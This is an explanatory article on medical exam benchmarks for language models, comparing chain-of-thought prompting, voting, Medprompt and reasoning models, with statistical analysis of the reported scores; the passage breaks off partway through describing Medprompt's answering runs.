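# Chain-of-thought prompting, Medprompt and reasoning models on medical question answering

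## The exam benchmarks, the prompting methods and the reasoning models

Medical question answering is a standard test of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers give a model multiple-choice questions from medical exams and count the share it gets right. In 2022 and 2023 they found that they could raise this share without changing the model, by rewriting the prompt, the text the model receives. They asked for step-by-step reasoning, put solved examples before the question, or collected several answers and chose the most common one. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) combined these techniques into a method they called Medprompt, which raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 above 90% on the best-known set of questions. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained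 to reason at length before it answers. Models of this kind matched or passed most of the earlier scores when given little more than the question.

### The question sets

Most of the headline results are scores on MedQA. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the dataset, which was collected from real and mock licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan, all freely accessible online. Studies in English use the American part, which follows the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), and score models on its 1,273 test questions. Jin and colleagues deleted one wrong option at random from each question to leave four. A five-option version also circulates, and its scores are not directly comparable. When they sampled 100 questions, 98 described a patient and two tested an isolated fact. The best system of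 2020 scored 36.7%, against 25% for guessing.

One of the questions, reworded and shortened, goes like this:

> A man of 27 comes to urgent care because urinating has hurt for three days. He and his girlfriend always use condoms, but on a recent trip to Cancun he had unprotected sex with someone else. He has type 1 diabetes, and his mother has rheumatoid arthritis. He has no fever, sores or rash. His urine contains white blood cells and tests positive for leukocyte esterase, an enzyme from those cells, yet a urine culture grows nothing. What is the most likely cause?
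>
> (A) *Chlamydia trachomatis*; (B) systemic lupus erythematosus; (C) *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*; (D) *Treponema pallidum*, the bacterium behind syphilis

The answer is A. White cells suggest inflammation in the urinary tract, and the negative culture makes the usual bacteria less likely but doesn't rule out *Chlamydia*, which does not grow in a routine culture. The trip explains the exposure. The mother's arthritis was probably included to make lupus a tempting wrong answer.

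*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) assembled about 193,000 four-option questions in 21 subjects from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training and from mock tests. Studies usually report scores on the 4,183 development questions, which come from one national exam, NEET PG. The questions average about 13 words, compared with about 117 in MedQA. A typical one is which of four ultrasound findings is most strongly associated with an abnormal number of chromosomes. Questions like this test recall, although the set also contains diagnosis, comparison and arithmetic. Strong human candidates average about 90%. The set remains in use, for example in *Medmarks* (2026), an open suite of medical benchmarks.

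*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) gives the model the evidence along with the question. It uses research papers whose titles are questions, such as whether statins before coronary bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) afterwards. The model reads the abstract without its conclusion and answers yes, no or maybe. In the statin study, 16% of patients on the drug developed the condition, compared with 33% of the others, so the answer is yes. The test portion has 500 questions. Always answering "yes" scores about 55%, and a single human scored 78%, which leaves a rather narrow range for comparing models.

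MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) covers 57 academic and professional subjects, of which medical studies usually take six. This selection comes from *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022), the Google paper that introduced the medical model Med-PaLM. The six are anatomy (135 questions), clinical knowledge (265), college medicine (173), medical genetics (100), professional medicine (272) and college biology (144), for a total of 1,089. The questions vary widely in difficulty. One anatomy question is simply which of four organs controls body temperature, sleep and appetite. Professional medicine uses USMLE questions, and according to *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), test-takers at the 95th percentile of that exam score around 87%.

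By the end of 2024 the leading models scored near the maximum on MedQA, and Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *MedXpertQA*, built a harder set. They started with 26,675 text questions, from sources that included licensing exams and 17 American specialty board exams, and removed those that were easy for people or models. For the model filter, they ran several weaker models four times on each question and removed it if any model answered correctly all four times. Two commercial models then reworded the remaining questions and added wrong options to make ten options per question, and licensed physicians reviewed the result. Medical students and trainees preparing for licensing exams average 42.6% on the text test set, which has 2,450 questions. This kind of filter lowers the scores of the models used in it, so absolute scores on MedXpertQA mean less than the gaps between models that were not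 used in the filtering.

### Prompting

*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) divides the ways of improving medical answers into those that change a model's parameters (the numbers that training sets) and those that don't. Prompting is in the second group, because the researcher changes only the text given to the model and how its output is used.

*Zero-shot* prompting gives the model no solved examples. The simplest version, a *plain prompt*, contains only the case of the man with painful urination, the four options and sometimes an instruction on the format of the answer. In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022) ended their plain prompts with "among A through D, the answer is", so that the model would produce a letter next. The model then has to infer *Chlamydia* from the urine test before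 it writes anything.

*Few-shot* prompting puts a few solved questions, often five, before the one the model has to answer. Before the man's case, the model might read a case of chest pain and a case of jaundice, each followed by the letter of its correct answer. The model picks up the task and the format from these examples, and its parameters don't change. Singhal and colleagues had clinicians help choose and write the examples for each question set. For PubMedQA they used three or fewer, because the abstracts take up so much of the text that the model can read at once. The choice of examples can change the score substantially.

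*Chain-of-thought* prompting gets the model to write intermediate steps before it gives the letter of its answer. In the few-shot form, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2022, every solved example contains its reasoning as well as its answer, and the model imitates the pattern. Kojima and colleagues showed in the same year that the sentence "Let's think step by step" can produce such reasoning without any examples. Liévin and colleagues used this second form in two passes. They first had the model generate the reasoning, then appended "Therefore, among A through D, the answer is" to get the letter. In the man's case, good reasoning would start from the inflammation, use the negative culture to rule out ordinary bacteria, connect the trip to a sexually transmitted infection, and set syphilis aside because there is no sore. The model produces each sentence from the text so far, including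 its own earlier steps, so the final letter can depend on conclusions that were not in the question, and an early mistake carries forward in the same way.

*Ensembling* means running the model several times on one question and taking the most common answer. To make the runs differ, the researcher raises the temperature, a setting that adds randomness to the choice of each token. If every run writes its own chain of thought, the technique goes by the name *self-consistency*. Liévin and colleagues write the resulting estimate as

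$$p(x \mid y) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}[x \in \hat{z}_i]$$

where $y$ is the prompt, $\hat{z}_1,\dots,\hat{z}_k$ are the sampled completions, and the indicator equals 1 when a completion gives $x$ as its answer. This is just a vote share. If three chains out of five end in A and two in D, A wins with 60%. Liévin and colleagues went as far as 100 samples per question.

Voting makes the model's most likely answer even more likely. If a single run on the man's case ends in A with probability 0.6 and in D otherwise, a majority vote over five independent runs gives A about 68% of the time. If the single-run probability is 0.4, the vote gives A only about 32% of the time, which is worse than a single run. Models can also be biased towards a position in the list, whatever option is there. *Choice shuffling* reorders the options between runs so that this bias does not decide the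 vote. Medprompt combines it with model-written chains of thought and solved examples similar to the question.

### Instruction models and reasoning models

An *instruction model*, such as GPT-4 or its successor GPT-4o, starts as a network trained to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Its developers then train it on tasks phrased as instructions, so that it carries out a request where the original network might only have continued the text. Flan-PaLM, the model used in Singhal and colleagues' experiments, is an early example. Its instruction data included some chains of thought, so the distinction between models with and without reasoning training is not entirely clear.

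A *reasoning model*, such as o1-preview or DeepSeek-R1, has been trained further, usually by reinforcement learning, to produce a long chain of reasoning before its answer. The chain consists of *reasoning tokens*, which the provider often hides from the user but charges for. Some of these models have a *reasoning effort* setting that makes the chain shorter or longer.

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, the reward, and questions with checkable answers supply one cheaply. A program compares the model's final answer with the key, or runs the code that the model wrote. The Chinese company DeepSeek took this to an extreme with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the company started from its base model DeepSeek-V3, used no human-written reasoning, and rewarded only correct answers and adherence to a format that sets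 the reasoning apart from the answer. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), works roughly as follows:

1. The model makes a group of attempts at one question, each with its own chain of reasoning.
2. A program gives each attempt its reward, say 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. An update to the parameters makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more probable, and those below it less probable.

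If the model attempted the man's case eight times and three attempts ended in A, the average reward would be 0.375 and the update would favor the three chains that led to A. This reward doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning. But chains that recheck a finding or rule out an option tend to reach correct answers more often, so they become more common. Over many questions, the model learns to write them by default, without being prompted to "think step by step".

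R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a longer training process for the full model. DeepSeek first collected thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning aimed partly at keeping the language consistent. It then trained the model further on selected outputs mixed with non-reasoning data, and finished with a round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning.

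Answers to medical exam questions can also be checked. Ren and colleagues point to AlphaMed, a model in which rule-based reinforcement learning on multiple-choice medical questions brought out reasoning without worked chains of thought to copy. The reward is noisy, though, because with four options a nonsensical chain reaches the right letter about a quarter of the time and gets full credit. Ren and colleagues also list many medical models trained on chains of thought that researchers obtained by prompting a stronger model, so prompting still plays a part in preparing the training data.

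### Two yardsticks for the scores

Methods on these benchmarks often differ by a point or two, and some of that is luck in which questions the test happens to contain. If a model's underlying success rate on such questions is $p$, its score on $n$ of them has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a score of 90% on MedQA, the standard error is about 0.8 points, so the 95% interval, roughly two standard errors each way, extends about 1.6 points on either side. On a 100-question subset, a score of 50% has a standard error of 5 points and an interval from about 40% to 60%.

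| Question set | Questions scored | Options | Score from guessing | Standard error at a score of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US) | 1,273 | 4 | 25% | 1.1 points |
| MedMCQA (development) | 4,183 | 4 | 25% | 0.6 points |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 3 | 33% (55% by always answering "yes") | 1.8 points |
| MMLU, six medical subjects | 1,089 | 4 | 25% | 1.2 points |
| MMLU, medical genetics alone | 100 | 4 | 25% | 4.0 points |
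| MedXpertQA (text) | 2,450 | 10 | 10% | 0.8 points |

Because of cost, Zuo and colleagues ran OpenAI's o1 on only a tenth of MedXpertQA, about 245 text questions. It scored 44.7%, with a standard error of about 3.2 points, so this result cannot establish that o1 did better than the human examinees, who scored 42.6%.

When two systems answer the same questions, the uncertainty in the difference between their scores can be smaller than the formula suggests, because questions that both get right or both get wrong don't help show which is better. Suppose a new system gets 40 MedQA questions right that an old one missed, and misses 20 that the old one got right. The gain is 1.6 points. If the two had taken separate tests, the standard error of that difference would be about 1.15 points, and the gain could easily be chance. Counting only the 60 questions that exactly one system got right lowers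 the standard error to about 0.6 points, and the gain looks real. A table of total scores doesn't include that count, so a reader often has to use the larger standard error. Neither calculation accounts for faults in the benchmark itself, such as wrong answer keys or questions that leaked into the training data.

The other measure of progress is the share of errors removed. Google's Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on MedQA and GPT-4 with Medprompt scored 90.2%. That gain of 3.7 points cut errors from 13.5% to 9.8%, a reduction of 27%. The same gain from a score of 50% would remove only about 7% of the errors. Near the top of the scale, error reduction is the fairer measure, but it can also mislead more easily. On the 100 medical genetics questions, one more correct answer raises a score from 98% to 99% and halves the errors.

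### Has training replaced the prompt?

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) still call chain-of-thought prompting "indispensable" in medicine in *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities*, published well over a year after o1-preview's release. The exam scores of reasoning models suggest that it no longer is, at least for those models. Comparing o1-preview's score with that of GPT-4 using Medprompt can't confirm this, because the models differ in more than their reasoning training, and a model that knew more medicine would also score higher on MedQA. Adding the older prompting techniques to a reasoning model would be a better test, as would comparing models that share a base but differ in how much they reason. The answer could well depend on the model and the question. An instruction model may still need to be asked to reason, and a 13-word question about a single fact leaves much less to reason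 about than a case involving a patient with a negative urine culture.

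## Experiments with chain-of-thought prompting on models without reasoning training

Most of the high medical scores of 2022 and 2023 came from prompts that combined a chain of thought (CoT) with solved examples and a vote over several answers, which makes it hard to tell what the written reasoning contributed. Several groups also published intermediate scores, from before all these techniques were combined. A single chain usually left a model's MedQA score about the same and lowered its MedMCQA score. Scores rose when researchers sampled many chains and took a vote.

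### One chain at a time

Liévin and colleagues began in 2022 with InstructGPT, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. They compared a plain prompt with zero-shot CoT, using five cues to start the reasoning, some general ("Let's think step by step") and some medical ("Let's derive the differential diagnosis"). On MedQA, the plain prompt scored 46.0% and the cues averaged 46.1%. On a sample of 1,000 MedMCQA questions, the plain prompt scored 44.0% and the cues averaged 40.4%. On PubMedQA, the score fell from 73.2% with the plain prompt to 59.9% with the cues, a drop far too large to be due to chance.

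Three of the five cues had the best scores in a trial on 100 validation questions, in which Liévin and colleagues compared 29 cues with the plain prompt. Scores in the trial ranged from 31% to 48%, and the plain prompt, which used no reasoning, scored 39%. The cue about the differential diagnosis tied for the highest score at 48%, an apparent gain of nine points over the plain prompt. On the full test set it scored 45.1%, the lowest of the five and slightly below the plain prompt. "Let's think step by step", which scored 40% in the trial, had the highest score on the full test set at 47.1%. The standard error on 100 questions is about 5 points, so the best score among 29 cues was probably inflated by chance.

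Codex, a related OpenAI model with extra training on program code, accepted longer prompts. This allowed Liévin and colleagues to add five solved examples, with or without written reasoning. At Google, Singhal and colleagues made the same comparison on the 540-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM. Both groups then sampled many chains per question and took a vote. Their scores, in percent, separate the ingredients:

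| Model and solved examples | What the model writes | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | Answer only | 46.0 | 44.0 | 73.2 |
| | One chain (average of five cues) | 46.1 | 40.4 | 59.9 |
| Codex, no examples | Answer only | 52.5 | 50.9 | 73.2 |
| | One chain | 52.9 | 46.8 | 53.4 |
| Codex, five examples | Answer only | 56.6 | 56.6 | 73.0 |
| | One chain | 56.2 | 52.0 | 76.4 |
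| | Vote over 100 chains | 60.2 | 59.7 | 78.0 |
| Flan-PaLM, three to five examples | Answer only | 60.3 | 56.5 | 79.0 |
| | One chain | 60.3 | 53.6 | 77.2 |
| | Vote over 11 chains | 67.6 | 57.6 | 75.2 |

On MedQA, few-shot examples alone raised Codex's accuracy by 4.1 percentage points. Adding chain-of-thought reasoning lowered it by 0.4 points, and majority voting then raised it by 4.0. Flan-PaLM scored the same with and without chain-of-thought reasoning, and majority voting then removed 18% of its errors. Singhal and colleagues wrote that they had not expected chain-of-thought prompting to give no improvement.

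Liévin and colleagues tested open models in 2023. Meta's Llama-2 70B scored 43.4% on MedQA with a plain prompt without examples and 57.4% with five examples that included chains of thought. The 14-point gain combines the effects of the examples and the chains, so it doesn't show how much chain-of-thought prompting contributed on its own. The chat version of the same model gained only 1.1 points from the same switch.

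The medical expert on Liévin's team annotated 50 of InstructGPT's chains on MedQA questions, and the errors suggest why the chains helped so little. Thirty-four of the chains ended in a wrong answer. Of these, 29 contained a faulty reasoning step, 25 showed wrong or missing knowledge, and 17 contained a misreading of the question or its context (a chain could have several faults). Nearly half of the 34 never narrowed the options down to one, and Liévin and colleagues suspect that the model then defaults to A or D. CoT could have helped only so much on many of these questions, because writing more steps can't supply a missing fact.

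Some chains also state the answer before the reasoning. In an example from Singhal and colleagues, a 65-year-old man has stiffness, a resting tremor and a shuffling gait, and an antiviral drug relieves his symptoms. The options include levodopa, the usual drug for Parkinson's disease, and amantadine, an antiviral that also treats it. Answering requires recognizing the disease and then using the word "antiviral" to choose between the drugs. Flan-PaLM got it right, but its explanation names amantadine first and gives the reasons afterwards, too late to affect the choice.

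### What a vote adds to a chain

Singhal and colleagues offer an explanation for the gain from voting in the journal version of their paper: many lines of reasoning can lead to an answer, and the one that the model happens to write may not be the most accurate. The probability that a CoT run ends in answer $x$ is

$$p(x) = \sum_{z} p(z)\, p(x \mid z)$$

where $z$ ranges over all the chains that the model could write. A single run at temperature zero follows just one of them, built from the likeliest token at each step. Suppose that for the man with painful urination this chain goes from his mother's arthritis to lupus, while chains with a total probability of 60% end in *Chlamydia*. The single run then gets the question wrong every time, and a vote over many samples almost always gets it right.

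With a plain prompt, the model answers with a single letter, so a vote over many samples will nearly always return the letter that temperature zero already picks as the most likely. Liévin and colleagues tested this directly only once, on the open model Vicuna 1.5 13B, which scored 41.6% on MedQA with a plain prompt and 41.7% with a vote over 100 plain answers. The gain from voting on MedQA therefore came partly from the chain of thought, even though the chain of thought alone did not raise the score.

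Voting over many chains of thought did not always improve accuracy. A vote over 50 chains raised Llama-2 70B's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.5%, but Vicuna scored 50.4% with a vote over 100 chains and 50.8% with a single chain. Voting does not correct a misconception that most of the chains share.

The share of sampled chains that agree on an answer can indicate how likely it is to be correct. Singhal and colleagues sampled 41 chains per MedQA question and withheld Flan-PaLM's answer when too few of them agreed. When they excluded the 45% of questions with the least agreement, the model scored 82.5% on the rest. Codex's vote shares were also roughly calibrated, so answers with 70% of the votes were correct about 70% of the time. A single chain gives no comparable signal, because a wrong chain can sound as confident as a correct one.

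### GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2

By March 2023, a better model raised accuracy far more than a better prompt did. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a plain prompt, and it scored 78.9% on MedQA. Adding five randomly chosen examples to the prompt raised this to 81.4%. Codex had needed 100 chains of thought per question to reach 60.2%.

Nori and colleagues also ran a small CoT experiment on the 376-question official USMLE sample exam, using the same kind of two-pass prompt as Liévin and colleagues. They reported no benefit but gave no score. GPT-4 scored 84.3% on this exam with the plain prompt, with a standard error of about 1.9 points, so they could have missed a gain of two or three points. They did not rule out that another prompt would work better, and Medprompt later improved accuracy with chains of thought that GPT-4 wrote itself.

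A second small experiment in the same paper compared two ways of choosing the solved examples. GPT-4 scored 82.3% on MedQA and 71.4% on MedMCQA with the examples that clinicians had helped choose for Flan-PaLM, and 81.4% and 72.4% with random examples. Expert selection of the examples apparently no longer mattered much.

Liévin and colleagues mislabel one figure from this study. They list 86.1% on MedQA as GPT-4's score with five examples and CoT, but the study reports it for GPT-4-base, the model before OpenAI tuned it for instructions and safety, answering directly without CoT. Comparing that score with the 78.9% above would wrongly attribute a gain of about seven points to CoT.

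Google's next model took the opposite approach and spent much more computation on each question. Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, fine-tuned the newer PaLM 2 on medical data, including the training questions of MedQA and MedMCQA, to make Med-PaLM 2. They then introduced a prompting method called *ensemble refinement*, which works as follows:

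1. The model receives the question after a few solved examples with written reasoning. It answers 11 times at a temperature above zero, and each response contains an explanation and an answer.
2. A new prompt repeats the original prompt and question, adds all 11 responses, and asks for a refined explanation and answer.
3. The model responds to this second prompt 33 times.
4. The most common of these 33 answers becomes the final one.

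This takes 44 calls per question. Its advantage over an ordinary vote is that the model can use the content of the explanations. Suppose six of the 11 responses in the case of the man with painful urination choose syphilis, and one of the others mentions that he has no sore. A vote would return syphilis. In the second stage, the model's input includes that objection, so it may change the answer. The second stage doesn't need identical answers to count, so the method could also work for free text, although Singhal and colleagues used it only for multiple choice because of the computation required.

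On MedQA, Med-PaLM 2 scored 79.7% with five examples without reasoning, 83.7% with a vote over 11 chains of thought, and 85.4% with ensemble refinement. (Its best-known score, 86.5%, belongs to a separately fine-tuned version.) There is no score for a single chain, so the effect of chain-of-thought without voting is unknown. Ensemble refinement beat voting by 1.7 points but used four times as many model calls, so a fair comparison would have used a vote over 44 chains. Adding chains sometimes improves accuracy, as when Codex scored 57.2% on MedQA with 20 chains and 60.2% with 100. The two Med-PaLM 2 ensemble scores also each have a standard error of about one point, so the evidence that refinement is better than voting is suggestive at best.

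The effects were smaller outside MedQA. On MedMCQA, the score was 71.3% with plain examples, 71.5% with the vote over eleven chains of thought per question, and 72.3% with refinement. The scores on the six medical subjects of MMLU correspond to a total of 964 correct answers out of 1,089 with plain examples, 963 with the vote, and 974 with refinement.

Accuracy on PubMedQA fell again, from 79.2% to 74.0% with the vote and 75.0% with refinement. The wording of the prompt seems at least partly responsible for this drop. After Singhal and colleagues revised the prompt using the development questions, Med-PaLM 2 reached 79.8% in a single run and 81.8% with a vote over 11 runs. Codex's results also fit this explanation, since a chain of thought lowered its accuracy on PubMedQA by 20 points when the prompt had no examples and raised it by 3.4 points when the prompt had five.

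### Small open models in 2026

In 2026, researchers were still testing CoT on instruction models, now mostly small ones that anyone can download. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason or Not to*, divide medical questions into those that need recall and those that need reasoning. Their method, selective CoT, is a prompt that tells the model to decide whether a question needs reasoning, and to write a chain before its answer only if it does.

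They tried this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Compared with generating a chain of thought for every question, it reduced running time by 13% to 45% across four question sets. On MedMCQA, Qwen produced 23% fewer tokens and its score went from 52.5% to 52.7%, while Llama's fell from 58.3% to 56.7%. On MedQA, Llama fell from 64.7% to 64.0% and Qwen from 57.1% to 54.6%. None of these changes is large compared with its standard error. The one big improvement, 5.7 points for Qwen on the Spanish exam questions of HeadQA, amounts to 14 questions out of 244.

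This comparison doesn't establish that chains are unnecessary for recall questions, because it lacks a plain prompt. If the chains weren't helping these models anyway, leaving out any of them, even at random, would have looked harmless. In a separate, more informative experiment on length, Zhan and colleagues asked Qwen for chains of 100 to 600 words. Accuracy rose up to about 200 or 300 words and then declined, so longer reasoning was not always better, at least for a model of this size with no special training in how to use it.

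Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, did include the plain prompt. They tested MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, on all 4,183 MedMCQA development questions:

| | Answer only | One chain |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 47.6% | 41.9% |
| Three solved examples | 35.7% | 40.8% |

Without examples, asking the model to reason changed 750 answers from correct to wrong and 512 from wrong to correct, a net loss of 238. By the paired calculation from the first section, the standard error of that net figure is about $\sqrt{750+512} \approx 36$ questions, so chance cannot explain the loss. With three examples, CoT instead raised accuracy by 5.1 points, partly because the examples had greatly lowered accuracy without CoT. After seeing them, the model answered A on 76% of the questions when it gave only a letter, although A is correct on 32%.

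Sadanandan and Behzadan attribute the loss to overthinking. When asked which drug treats acute gout, MedGemma correctly answers colchicine with a plain prompt. With CoT, it notes that colchicine works for acute attacks, but then discusses side effects and finally answers allopurinol, which doctors use for long-term prevention. When asked for the longest cranial nerve, it first identifies the vagus, then considers the combined length of the trigeminal nerve's branches and answers trigeminal.

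The way outputs were cut off and scored can explain at least some of the 238 questions. Sadanandan and Behzadan limited every output to 256 tokens, about 200 words, and their program took the first valid letter in the output as the answer. In one of their examples, a baby has a white patch in the mouth that rubs off, and the correct answer is D, candidiasis. The chain covers the options in order, starting with "A) Tuberculosis" and a comment that it is rare in children, and reaches the limit partway through B, so the program recorded A. Sadanandan and Behzadan scored outputs without a readable answer as wrong, and point out that these were rare, 1.4% with the plain prompt and 2.1% with CoT, which could account for less than one point of the loss. The 2.1% doesn't include the candidiasis example, because the program counted it as a successful reading. The rule might also misread finished chains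 in which option A comes first and the answer comes at the end.

MedGemma's 256-token limit probably cut off many of its chains of thought. On the same 4,183 questions, with a limit of 1,024 tokens, Qwen averaged 359 tokens per answer and Llama 522, as calculated from Zhan and colleagues' figures. Both averages are well above 256, although the prompts and models were different.

The share of A answers allows a rough estimate of the damage. With CoT, the recorded answer was A on 52.3% of questions. Suppose that a share $t$ of the chains counted as A whatever they were going to conclude, and that the other chains chose A at a rate $a$. Then

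$$t = \frac{0.523 - a}{1 - a}$$

If the other chains chose A as often as the plain prompt did (45.9% of the time), $t$ is about 12%. If they chose A only as often as it is correct (32.2%), $t$ is about 30%. An automatic A is right 32.2% of the time, compared with 47.6% for the plain prompt, so each percentage point of $t$ lowers accuracy by about 0.15 points. The scoring could therefore plausibly explain between 1.8 and 4.6 of the 5.7 points lost, assuming that the affected questions were of average difficulty and that some of MedGemma's preference for A does not come from considering the options in order. Both of the overthinking examples above also ended in option A.

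Other results in the study also call for caution. When Sadanandan and Behzadan shuffled the answer options, MedGemma's score fell to 27.3%, close to guessing. Yet in another experiment, on 1,000 of the questions, it averaged 45.1% over four different orders of the options. These results are hard to reconcile. When they skipped the written answer and compared the probabilities of the letters A to D as the next token, MedGemma-4B scored 51.8%, four points above its best prompt. Evidently, some correct answers were lost when the model wrote its answer or when that answer was recorded as a letter. But even if better scoring recovered everything CoT lost, CoT would only match the plain prompt's 47.6%, and comparing letter probabilities would still score higher without generating any text.

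### Clinical notes

The largest study of CoT in medicine uses clinical text, which is less tidy than exam questions. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks built from health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. One prompt asked for only the final answer, and the other added a request to solve the task step by step. CoT lowered the average scores of 82 models, including GPT-4o (by 3.5 points) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (by 1.6). Of the 13 models that improved, ten gained less than a point, and the largest gain was 2.2 points. The result also held for the four models on which Wu and colleagues tried several rewordings of both prompts.

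Weaker models lost more points with CoT. Format may again explain part of this. Wu and colleagues limited one analysis to models that gave a valid answer more than 90% of the time under CoT, which implies that some did not. But format is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because even a model as capable as GPT-4o lost 3.5 points.

Wu and colleagues also ranked each model's answers by chain length and compared them with plain answers to the same items. For GPT-4o, the loss relative to plain answers grew from roughly 5% among the shortest chains to 15% among the longest. Because the comparison used the same items, the pattern can't be explained just by harder items getting longer chains. Length still may not have caused the errors, since a chain may also become long because the reasoning is already going badly. The loss was smaller for chains that mentioned more of the medical concepts in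 the original text. Numbers, units and laboratory abbreviations were overrepresented in chains that led to wrong answers.

These findings fit the tasks. Many of the 87 tasks ask a model to find things in a text, and for some of these it gets credit only if it recovers an item with all its details. The answer is already in the text, and a model that first paraphrases the text in a chain of thought can drop or alter something. For question answering and summaries, Wu and colleagues scored word overlap with a reference answer, so a change of wording could lower the score without any medical error. Their result is good evidence against asking for a chain of thought by default when a model is reading records, but much weaker evidence about MedQA, where the model has to infer something that the question does not state.

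*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) reports a small experiment on clinical inference in which CoT instead slightly raised the mean accuracy of six models, from 19.6% to 22.6%. GPT-4o stayed at 15%, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini gained the most, 7.8 points, contrary to Wu and colleagues' finding that weaker models lose the most accuracy. But the test had only 40 items, so 7.8 points is about three items. The chains often repeated a percentage or a clinician's opinion from the text to support an answer that the model seemed to have already chosen, like the explanation that began with amantadine.

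### Recall questions and case questions

MedQA consists almost entirely of patient cases, while MedMCQA leans towards short factual questions. If reasoning helps with cases but not with recall, CoT should affect scores on the two sets differently, and it does. In the four comparisons by Liévin and colleagues and Singhal and colleagues that hold the number of examples fixed, a single chain of thought changed the MedQA score by between −0.4 and +0.4 points, but lowered the MedMCQA score by 3.6, 4.1, 4.6 and 2.9 points. The first three losses come from one sample of 1,000 questions and two closely related models, so they aren't independent, but the fourth, for Flan-PaLM, was measured on the full set of 4,183 questions. MedGemma's loss without examples is consistent with this pattern, though there are doubts about its scoring.

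Voting over several chains of thought also helped more on MedQA than on MedMCQA. Compared with direct answers prompted with the same number of examples, it raised Flan-PaLM's accuracy by 7.3 points on MedQA and 1.1 on MedMCQA, and Med-PaLM 2's by 4.0 and 0.2. Codex's gains were closer together, at 3.6 points on MedQA and 3.1 on MedMCQA.

Chain-of-thought prompting can help with a clinical case because the model can work out a diagnosis first and use it to answer the question. A recall question, such as which cranial nerve is the longest, has no useful intermediate step. The model has either learned the fact or not, and if it has, each extra sentence before the answer is another chance to switch to a wrong one.

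This evidence has a weakness, however, because MedQA and MedMCQA also differ in length, country and the quality of their answer keys, and the MMLU subjects don't show the same pattern. Med-PaLM 2's anatomy score rose from 77.8% to 80.0% with voting and then to 84.4% with refinement, although anatomy is mostly recall. Its score on professional medicine, which uses USMLE questions, fell from 95.2% to 93.4% and then 92.3%. These are small sets, and the changes amount to nine more correct answers in anatomy and eight fewer in professional medicine. Liévin and colleagues also report that U-PaLM, a Google model without instruction tuning, got 27 of 31 professional-medicine questions right when it answered directly and 18 when it used a chain of thought.

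Chain-of-thought prompting probably helps less on recall questions than on clinical cases, and a single chain usually lowers scores on recall questions by a few points. But a single chain did not improve scores on the cases either. On MedQA, only fairly large models (Codex, Flan-PaLM, Llama-2 70B and Med-PaLM 2) clearly improved, and only when researchers generated between 11 and 100 chains per question.

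## How Medprompt works and what its component tests found

In March 2023, Nori and colleagues found no benefit from asking GPT-4 to think step by step on medical questions. Eight months later they published Medprompt, a method with which GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA. In their tests of its components, chain-of-thought reasoning contributed the largest share of the gain. Medprompt places solved examples before each question, with reasoning written by GPT-4. It also used a newer version of GPT-4, which accounts for part of the improvement over the March results.

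### The algorithm

Medprompt has a preparation stage, run once for each question set, and an answering stage, run for each test question. Preparation needs a training set of exam questions that have known answers and are not part of the test.

1. An embedding model, OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, turns each training question into a vector. This is a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
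2. GPT-4 reads the training question and its options, writes a chain of thought and ends with a letter.
3. If the letter agrees with the answer key, the program stores the question, its vector, the chain and the answer in a bank of examples. If not, it discards the question.
4. When a test question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the program retrieves the five nearest questions in the bank.
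5. The program builds a prompt from these five examples, with their chains of thought, followed by the test question with its options in random order.
6. GPT-4 writes a chain of thought and chooses a letter.
7. The program repeats steps 5 and 6, with a new order of options each time, until it has five answers. The most common one is final.

"Nearest" in step 4 means the smallest cosine distance between the vector $v_q$ of a stored question and the vector $v_Q$ of the test question:

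$$\text{dist}(v_q, v_Q) = 1 - \frac{v_q \cdot v_Q}{\|v_q\|\,\|v_Q\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so the distance is 0 when they point the same way. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25 and the distance is 0.04.

Step 3 checks only the final letter, so a chain that reaches the correct answer through bad reasoning stays in the bank, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge. The check also works only if GPT-4 hasn't been given the correct answer. Their description is inconsistent on this point. In places they write of giving GPT-4 the question together with its correct answer, but the algorithm and the prompt template have it predict the answer. The filter also tends to remove the questions that GPT-4 finds hardest, so the bank consists mostly of problems that the model could already solve. To keep more of the hard questions, Nori and colleagues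 generated several chains for each training question, with the options in different orders, and kept those that reached the correct answer.

Take again the man with painful urination and a negative urine culture. The five nearest examples might include a man with a discharge and a woman with a genital sore, each with GPT-4's reasoning. The five runs could then go like this:

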